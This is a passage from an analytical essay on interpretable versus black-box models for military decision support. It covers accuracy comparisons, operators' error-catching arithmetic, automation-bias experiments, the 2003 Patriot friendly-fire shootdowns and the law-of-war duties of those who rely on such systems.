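$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Anyone can plot each $f$ and see how much, say, a vehicle's speed adds to the score. The usual black-box alternative for tabular data is a set of *gradient-boosted trees*, often hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the remaining errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a widely used program for building them.

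Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared an EBM with XGBoost and a neural network on six public datasets. The table gives the EBM's result and the better of the two black-box results. The measure for the first three datasets is root-mean-square error, a typical size of error that gives large misses more weight, so lower is better. The measure for the other three is AUC, for which higher is better.

| Dataset | EBM with pairs | Better black box |
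|---|---|---|
| House prices in California (error) | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bicycle hire (error) | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Survival on the *Titanic* (AUC) | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Income of American adults (AUC) | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.831 | 0.824 |

The EBM did at least as well on four of the six. Some of these differences could be due to chance, and Koike did not tune the black boxes to each dataset, which might have improved them. On bicycle hire, the EBM's error was 22 per cent higher than the better black box's.

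In the bicycle data, the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model also depends on which models count as interpretable. A linear model had an error of 141.9, and an EBM with only a separate curve for each feature had 99.8. Such curves cannot express, for example, that eight in the morning is busy only on working days. Adding surfaces for pairs of features cut the error to 49.4.

Koike doubts that people can read those surfaces, because they are full of irregular bumps that nobody can check against expert knowledge. His own model uses 15 components, each a single smooth hill or dip over two features. Its error on the bicycle data was 66.0. Interpretability raised the error by about 9 bicycles under the looser standard and by about 25 under Koike's stricter one.

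*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. It also notes that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tabular data. A contractor who offers a neural network for such data may therefore be offering neither the most readable model nor the most accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable. On two datasets, the network matched all the standard black boxes tested, and on another it was slightly less accurate than XGBoost.

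The evidence supports Rudin's claim that a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is not inevitable, but even for tabular data it does not show that interpretability never reduces accuracy. The loss of accuracy varies so much between datasets and measures that an army would have to determine it for each system. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would provide the necessary figures.

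### Images, radar, sonar and language

The results for tabular data do not carry over to photographs. Rudin herself writes that enormously complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing. She attributes this to the lack of noise. Chance partly determines whether a prisoner will reoffend, but not whether a photograph contains a chair. Image models can therefore improve until they make almost no mistakes, and fewer models are equally good.

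Military photographs are often less clear than this. A vehicle covering 20 pixels under a camouflage net may be a tank or a lorry, and no model can classify it with certainty. Such noise could make more models equally accurate, but it would not make any of them readable. A simple rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 cannot recognise a turret that may be anywhere in the picture, so Rudin's condition that simple models can approximate complex ones is still not met.

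For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training photographs that it has learned to treat as typical. To identify a sparrow, it compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. A vehicle classifier of this type could show an officer that it had matched a turret in the new photograph with a turret in an old one. The network uses these similarities to calculate the label, whereas a heatmap made afterwards plays no part in the calculation. According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from.

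But a prototype network is only partly interpretable. It learns which image parts to treat as similar, in a way the officer cannot follow. It might match two turrets because of their shape or because of the mud on them. By this looser standard, interpretability may reduce accuracy on images very little, if at all, but a vehicle classifier that a person could follow all the way from pixels to label would probably be much less accurate.

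Raw radar and sonar data are more like photographs than tables, since the strength of one echo at one instant means very little by itself. But radar systems routinely turn echoes into tracks, which give an object's speed, height and heading, so a model that classifies tracks works on a table of meaningful quantities. Interpretability is therefore likely to reduce accuracy much less for tracks than for raw echoes, although this is an inference from the form of the data, not a measured result.

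Interpretable models can hardly be compared with black-box models on open-ended language tasks, because none is a viable alternative. A scorecard, for example, cannot process a hundred intelligence reports or draft an operations order.

The table applies this reasoning to the military functions introduced at the start, with maintenance forecasts added as a less dangerous case.

| Function | Main input | Likely cost of an interpretable model |
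|---|---|---|
| Maintenance forecasts | Mileage, age, earlier faults | Often small |
| Air and missile defence | Tracks with speed, height and heading | Often small |
| Air and missile defence | Raw radar echoes | Probably large |
| Target recognition | Photographs and video | Large for a fully readable model, perhaps small for a prototype network |
| Flight control | Speed, height and angles, many times a second | Uncertain, because small errors can build up over a flight |
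| Proposing targets | Records, images and intercepted messages | Small for weighing named pieces of evidence, large for reading images and messages |
| Planning | Text | No comparable interpretable model |

Engineers can also combine the two kinds of model. A neural network could measure a vehicle's length in a photograph and report whether it has tracks and a turret, and a short scorecard could then use these findings to label the vehicle. If the network reported a turret, an officer could look at the photograph and disagree. The scorecard would be readable, but the network would still be a black box, and its mistakes would affect the score.

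### Errors that remain after a person has checked

Test accuracy is the wrong final measure for a system that advises people, because an error does harm only if nobody catches it. Let $e$ be a model's error rate and $c$ the share of its errors that operators catch and correct. If they never overrule a correct output, the share of cases that end in error is

$$e(1-c)$$

Suppose a black box errs in 5 per cent of cases. Its operators cannot see why it gives a label, so they catch only 10 per cent of its errors. An interpretable model errs in 8 per cent, but its operators can see when it relies on something silly, and they catch half of its errors. These figures are invented. In 10,000 cases they give:

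| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 500 | 800 |
| Errors that operators catch | 50 | 400 |
| Errors that remain | 450 (4.5%) | 400 (4.0%) |

The less accurate model leads to fewer final errors. The break-even catch rate for the interpretable model follows from setting the two results equal:

$$0.08(1-c)=0.045\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=0.4375$$

Operators must therefore catch about 44 per cent of the interpretable model's errors before it does better than the black box. The required rate rises quickly as the interpretable model gets worse:

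| Error rate of the interpretable model | Catch rate needed to match the black box |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 6% | 25% |
| 8% | 44% |
| 12% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 77.5% |

On a table of vehicle records, the models' accuracy might differ by a percentage point, and a modest improvement in catching errors would make up the difference. On photographs, operators might have to catch three-quarters of a fully readable model's mistakes, and they would then be doing most of the recognition themselves.

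The assumption that operators never overrule a correct output matters a great deal. If they wrongly overrule a share $o$ of correct outputs, the final error rate becomes

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)\,o$$

The interpretable model in the example gives 9,200 correct outputs. If its operators wrongly overruled 50 of them, or about 0.54 per cent, its advantage over the black box would disappear, provided that the black box's operators made no such mistakes. A readable model gives operators more reasoning to dispute, so they might reject more correct outputs as well as more incorrect ones. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although missing a tank and attacking a bus have very different consequences.

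Only experiments can show how many errors people catch with each kind of model, and people may not catch more with interpretable ones. In a survey by Bell and colleagues, people were no better at predicting the outputs of interpretable models than those of black boxes.

In an autonomous weapon system, nobody checks the label before the strike, so $c$ is zero for both models and the final error rates are 5 and 8 per cent. Operators of a missile-defence gun have only a few seconds to check, so $c$ is close to zero for them too. When a weapon acts alone, using an interpretable model with lower test accuracy is justified only if the model helps engineers find faults before the weapon is used, as happened with the manhole data, or predict where it will fail.

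### Costs and benefits outside the formula

Interpretable models usually take less time and computing power to run. A scorecard with five features needs five multiplications, while the small vehicle classifier described earlier needs about five million per photograph and large networks need billions. This matters on a cheap drone with a small battery and no connection to a distant computer. The saving disappears if the scorecard needs a neural network to measure its features. It also disappears with a prototype network, which runs an entire deep network before making any comparisons.

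A model with many inputs also gives people more chances to enter something wrongly. Rudin makes this point about the 130 or more items in COMPAS. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of items, the chance that a form with 130 items contains at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

An intelligence database filled in by tired staff would have the same weakness, and a test on clean data would not reveal it.

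Building a good interpretable model takes more work. Someone who understands the task must choose meaningful features, and the computer must search for a model that is both accurate and small. For a set of rules or a tree, Rudin writes the problem as

$$\min_{f}\left(\frac{\text{number of training errors}}{n}+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training cases, and $\lambda$ is the accuracy the developer would give up to make the model one rule or leaf smaller. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible model would take impossibly long even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most candidates, and found the best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute.

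Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models, but argues that analysts' time still costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. Her argument is convincing for a system that an army will use for years, but less so if an enemy changes its vehicles or tactics every few weeks and engineers must keep choosing new features by hand. Even then, engineers may see sooner what has stopped working if they can interpret the model.

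A simple model may also be easier for an enemy to defeat. Rudin doubts that secrecy is a good defence against people who try to game a model. In her view, a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so a borrower who learns how to raise a credit score should become a better borrower by raising it. This reasoning fails in war, where an enemy who learns that the model adds three points for a turret can hide or fake one. Some features, such as speed, are harder to fake, because a missile that slowed down to look like an airliner would be easier to shoot down.

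Complexity gives only limited protection, because an enemy who captures a black box can test pictures on it until one fools it, without understanding its weights. An army can also classify a scorecard as secret and still show it to its own crews. But captured crews could reveal a scorecard's five features from memory, which they could not do with a black box's five million weights.

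## What operators need to understand, and what explanations do to their decisions

Whether an interpretable model leads to fewer final errors than a black box depends on how many errors its operators catch. Researchers have measured this in experiments, mostly with civilian volunteers. The best-documented military evidence comes from two accidents in 2003, when American crews accepted wrong outputs from an air-defence system and shot down friendly jets.

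### The four outcomes of advice

An output can be right or wrong, and the person who receives it can accept or reject it. For an officer who checks the vehicles that a classifier has labelled military, this gives four outcomes:

| | Officer accepts the label | Officer rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is military | Correct decision | A tank escapes because the officer overruled a correct label |
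| The vehicle is civilian | A bus goes on the target list | Correct decision, because the officer caught the error |

*Calibrated reliance* means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Some researchers call this appropriate reliance, as in the title of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Reliance is a behavior rather than an attitude like trust, so an officer who distrusts the classifier may still accept its label because there is no time to look at the photograph.

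*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes acting on wrong advice from failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues' example of this aversion is the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

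An explanation can improve overall accuracy and still make the worst errors more common. In an invented example, a classifier gives 1,000 labels, 900 of them right, and rejecting a wrong label always leads to the right decision. Without explanations, officers accept 80 per cent of the right labels and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Explanations make them more willing to accept any label, and the rates rise to 90 and 60 per cent.

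| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 720 | 810 |
| Right labels rejected | 180 | 90 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 850 |

The officers make 70 more correct decisions, but they also accept 20 more wrong labels. If accepting a wrong label does $w$ times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good when

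$$90+60w > 180+40w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w>4.5$$

For an officer choosing targets, $w$ could easily be higher than that. Therefore, an experiment that reports only overall accuracy, or only how often people agreed with the machine, cannot show whether the machine's explanations are safe to use.

### Different decisions need different knowledge

Lindelauf and Meerveld ask what level and type of explainability an object detector should offer its end user or commander. The answer depends on the decision each person has to make.

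| Person | Decision | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to repair or retrain | Which inputs cause errors, and what in the code or model produces them |
| Commander | Whether, where and in which mode to use the system | Where it fails, how often, and what the crew can still override |
| Operator | Whether to accept this output now | What the output is based on, what else could produce it, and how to check |
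| Investigator | What went wrong and who could have prevented it | What the sensors recorded, what the screen showed and what the crew had learned |

One explanation will rarely serve all four. A developer can spend a day studying 300 inputs that confuse a classifier, but a missile crew needs to know the two or three confusions likely on tonight's mission. Much of what an operator needs is general knowledge that instructors can teach before the mission, so it need not appear on a screen.

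### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system that entered service in the 1980s. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the jet a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should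 answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The battery's crew could see the computer's classification but not how weak its basis was. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave its aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for another, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

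If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

A list of the computer's reasons might not have saved the Tornado. The list would have correctly described the object as descending, approaching and not answering, but the operators also needed to know that a friendly jet with a broken transponder would produce the same list.

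On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's public summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile.

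*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account of the order. After the accidents, John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the crews' performance. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any shot, but left the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and the system fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar and found White's jet. If the same interference affected both batteries, their agreement was not independent evidence. In Hawley's account, the officer also needed to understand the firing mode, which no explanation of the track's classification would have covered.

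The Patriot accidents show the harm that can follow when a system is opaque to its users but not to its developers. They are not evidence about machine learning, because people wrote Patriot's classification rules by hand. In the Army report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes that tests had already revealed errors in classifying tracks, but that knowledge of them did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as rote drill. Patriot officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). With a learned classifier, even the developers might not have known which aircraft it would confuse with missiles.

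The crews also misjudged how likely a real missile was. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, although this was only one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The board found that a largely automatic system, whose operators had learned to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

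The Army later taught crews to query the system and check its classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script, and that training had not become much longer. Friendly fire also occurred with another system in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

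### Explanations in experiments

Most research on explanations never tests them on people, as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports. Some studies that do involve people ask which explanations they like. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), 839 American volunteers read about AI-assisted decisions and chose the explanations they preferred. Such preferences can help a designer, but people may prefer an explanation that makes them worse at spotting errors.

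DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in the experiments, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. DARPA had planned to test the systems on common problems but let the teams work on many different ones, so the results do not show which method is best. It had also hoped for a computational model of how people understand explanations, but the psychologists produced only descriptive ones.

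When the programme ended, its managers reported that people preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of understanding the explanations could hinder them. The managers also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. They found no universal solution, because different users needed different explanations, and said that an explanation's effect remained difficult to measure.

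Other experiments contradict the encouraging result about wrong outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports several experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its weights and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its advice more closely. For some unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting this.

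The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded people. In a further experiment, they pointed out what was unusual about a flat, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. The invented comparison in the discussion of accuracy assumed that operators catch more of an interpretable model's errors, but in the earlier experiment people who could see the weights caught fewer large errors. Seeing the weights did make the model more predictable, which helps a commander decide where to use it.

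Bansal and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) studied explanations of individual outputs. About 1,600 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law-school entrance test. They had help from an AI about as accurate as they were, so each had a good chance to correct the other. On some tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, as in the table of 1,000 labels.

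The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It was clearest on tasks where people had to decide between options, as a target analyst does. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

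An average over so many tasks can hide a good explanation among many poor ones. Given that average, though, a contractor who adds a heatmap to a classifier cannot assume that officers will catch more errors, and has to test whether they do.

### Automation bias among the public and at West Point

Researchers can separate the effect of advice from people's own opinions by asking them to answer before they see the advice. Otherwise, an officer who agrees with the machine may have reached the same conclusion without it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used this method with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

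Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

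People with almost no experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make some soldiers more prone to automation bias, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 civilians from the 2022 experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI and were more cautious about its accuracy. Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans was minus 6.9 per cent among cadets and plus 26.6 per cent among civilians.

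The cadets changed their answers roughly six-tenths as often as the civilians. The rates were 14 and 23 per cent in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text. By the text's figures, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of better calibration and suggest that military education may be responsible.

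Sensitivity to how well an adviser has been tested is a good sign, but the cadets' lower rate of changing their answers is harder to interpret. The experiment had four kinds of accurate advice and four kinds of inaccurate advice, so if all were equally common, the advice was right only half the time. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance, and the best strategy is to ignore it. Cadets who ignored good advice as readily as bad advice would therefore have looked equally well calibrated. The cadets also had more reason than the civilians to keep their answers, because they were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and the civilians in only 52 per cent.

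The samples were also collected three years apart, 72 per cent of the cadets were men compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and the cadets received a small amount of course credit. No participant saw an explanation, so the experiment provides some evidence about automation bias among future officers but none about whether explanations would reduce it.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong output more convincing

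An explanation should change an operator's mind only if it tends to look different for right and wrong outputs. Let $a$ be the chance that an explanation looks convincing when the output is right, and $b$ the chance that it looks convincing when the output is wrong. After a convincing explanation, the odds that the output is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

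Suppose 950 of a classifier's 1,000 labels are right, and its heatmaps look convincing for 90 per cent of the right labels and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The officer then sees convincing maps for 855 right labels and 15 wrong ones, so a label with a convincing map has a 98.3 per cent chance of being right. But a method that only traces the outlines of objects produces a convincing map almost every time. If its maps look convincing for 90 per cent of both right and wrong labels, the chance stays at 95 per cent, and the map should not make the officer more confident.

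People have few ways to find out $a$ and $b$ for themselves, so they may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. This would account for the higher acceptance that Bansal and colleagues observed. Most explanations also give only the reasons supporting the machine's answer. The Patriot crew would have seen three true statements that were consistent with a missile, but no reminder that they were also consistent with a Tornado.

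Explanations also take up operators' attention. An operator who studies a heatmap for five seconds has five seconds less to examine the photograph. Puscas (2022) warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that displays meant to make AI transparent add complexity, which can compromise human control.

People may also reasonably skip checking an AI's answer when it takes more effort than it seems worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with 731 participants who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was difficult and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. A path drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A heatmap over a turret doesn't make the AI's answer easy to check, because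 the officer still has to look at the vehicle and decide what it is.

More reliable systems can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors from this bias when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has good reason to accept the next one and has had little practice rejecting wrong ones.

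### Designs that make people check, and the time they take

Cognitive forcing designs require people to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*, in which 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer to appear, or ask for it. Each design could be combined with an explanation. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an answer and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The benefits were greatest for people who enjoy mental effort.

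A military version could hide a classifier's label until the officer has entered their own. This works only if the officer can do the task unaided, and it takes as long as an unaided judgement. If a system proposes 100 targets a day and each independent judgement takes ten minutes, the requirement adds 16 hours and 40 minutes of work a day. A commander who bought the system to save that time will be tempted to drop the requirement.

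Under a faster design, operators check only the labels whose explanations look odd. In the example with 950 right labels out of 1,000, the heatmap looks odd for 95 right labels and 35 wrong ones. Rejecting all 130 would be a mistake, because 73 per cent of them are right. But if a thorough check takes five minutes and always finds the truth, checking these 130 would take just under 11 hours and catch 35 of the 50 errors. Checking all 1,000 would take more than 83 hours. This design would miss the other 15 errors, because their heatmaps look convincing.

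Designers can also show what else would produce the same output, although this is of little use if the crew cannot check the alternatives. For the Tornado, the screen might have shown that a landing aircraft with a faulty transponder also met the criteria, with an instruction to ask headquarters about returning flights. The crew could have read this in a few seconds of the minute they had, but the answer might have taken much longer, because the battery's only link to headquarters ran through its neighbour.

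Time limits rule out some designs. In the experiment in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), players had one AI adviser for defence, another for attack, and 30 seconds for each decision. A crew facing 12 missiles in a minute has five seconds per missile. Hawley accepts that operators who supervise every shot too closely in such an attack could be overwhelmed, and that a high level of automation is then necessary. The useful decision then comes earlier, when a commander judges whether friendly aircraft are likely to be in the area and chooses which mode to use.

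### Whether trained crews would do better

Most volunteers in these experiments had never done the task before, and their mistakes put nobody's life at risk. One can reasonably argue that trained crews would do better with explanations designed for their task. They know what a real turret looks like, so they can recognise an absurd heatmap. They can also practise with the system until they learn which explanations accompany its mistakes. The maze experiment supports part of this argument, because the explanation suited the task and people did check the answers.

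Medicine has tested AI explanations better than the military has so far, because medical researchers have given them to professionals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. Some clinicians then saw the outputs of a model deliberately biased, for example, towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Others saw such outputs together with heatmaps that could have revealed the bias.

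| Help given to the clinicians | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Unlike Bansal's volunteers, these professionals did not handle bad advice worse when they saw explanations, but the explanations did not protect them much either. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations better suited to their users, written in terms that dermatologists use themselves. In an experiment with 116 dermatologists, these explanations increased their confidence and trust but did not make their diagnoses more accurate than they were with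 the AI's advice alone.

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists judged 82 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports a similar problem in aviation, where interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

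Military training can make operators either more or less trusting of a system. The Patriot crews were fully trained, and that training included learning to trust the system. West Point may teach more caution, but the cadets were not operators and received advice that was probably no better than chance. Crews might learn more from long practice with one system, as dog handlers do with one dog, than from any explanation on a screen. None of the experiments above gave trained military operators explanations of a learned system's outputs and then counted all four outcomes.

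Such an experiment would take many hours of crew time. Suppose an army wants to know whether a new display raises the share of wrong outputs that crews catch from 40 to 60 per cent. By a standard calculation, it needs to test crews on about 95 wrong outputs with each display, old and new, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the classifier errs in 5 per cent of cases, crews must judge 1,900 outputs with each display, which takes about 32 hours at one a minute. Repeated decisions by the same crews are not independent, so the number of outputs needed would be higher.

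Researchers can save time by adding wrong outputs, as Horowitz and Kahn did. But crews who see an error every few minutes are likely to stay more alert than crews who see one a month. General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An army would have to hide occasional errors in long, uneventful exercises to learn whether an explanation helps in that minute.

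## What the law of war asks of a person who relies on an opaque system

An officer who accepts a wrong label and fires a missile at a bus may have broken the law. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, although the United States accepts that the treaty's basic rules on attacks bind every state as customary law.

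### The rules on attacks

Under the rule of *distinction* in Article 48, armed forces must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations "only against military objectives". Article 52 adds a presumption about buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. An attacker who is in doubt whether the enemy is using such a building for military action must presume that it is not.

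The rule of *proportionality*, in Article 51, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the harm and advantage the attacker expects beforehand, not on the outcome.

Article 57, on *precautions in attack*, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Several states declared on joining the treaty that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. A missile-defence crew with ten seconds to decide therefore has to do less to verify a target than a planning staff with a week.

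None of these articles mentions software or explanations. Lyngaas notes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report from May 2026, that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in making them. Any duty to understand a system therefore has to come from the general rules.

### An argument for a duty to understand

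The argument for such a duty has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before an attack, somebody must judge from the available information whether the target is military and how much civilian harm to expect.
2. That judgement must be reasonable.
3. Nobody can reasonably weigh a recommendation without access to its grounds.
4. So a person who relies on a system's recommendation must, to some degree, understand it.

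The need for a judgement follows almost directly from the treaty, because only people can "plan or decide upon" an attack in the sense of Article 57. When they must judge is more open to dispute. An officer who uses a decision-support system can judge each target separately, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand everything the weapon might attack while it is active.

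Courts and states have long read a standard of reasonableness into these rules, although the word "reasonable" does not appear in them. In 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available". This standard protects a commander who was misled by evidence that seemed sound, but offers less protection to one who did not look at better evidence within reach.

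The weakest premise is that nobody can weigh a recommendation without knowing its grounds. In the opening example, only 16 per cent of the vehicles that the classifier labelled military were military. An officer who knows this figure can conclude that a "military" label cannot justify a strike on its own. The officer has then weighed the label properly without knowing what in the photograph produced it.

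Even in familiar conditions, though, a track record shows only how reliable the system's labels are in general. Article 57 concerns the particular object under attack, so the officer still has to verify this vehicle, for example by looking at it.

The officer also has to know where the recommendation came from. Suppose an analyst has no idea at first whether a walled site is military, so the odds are 1 to 1. A database lists it as military, and such an entry is nine times as likely for a military site as for a civilian one. An AI system then recommends the site as a target, and its recommendations carry the same weight. If the database and the system are independent, the odds become

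$$1\times 9\times 9=81$$

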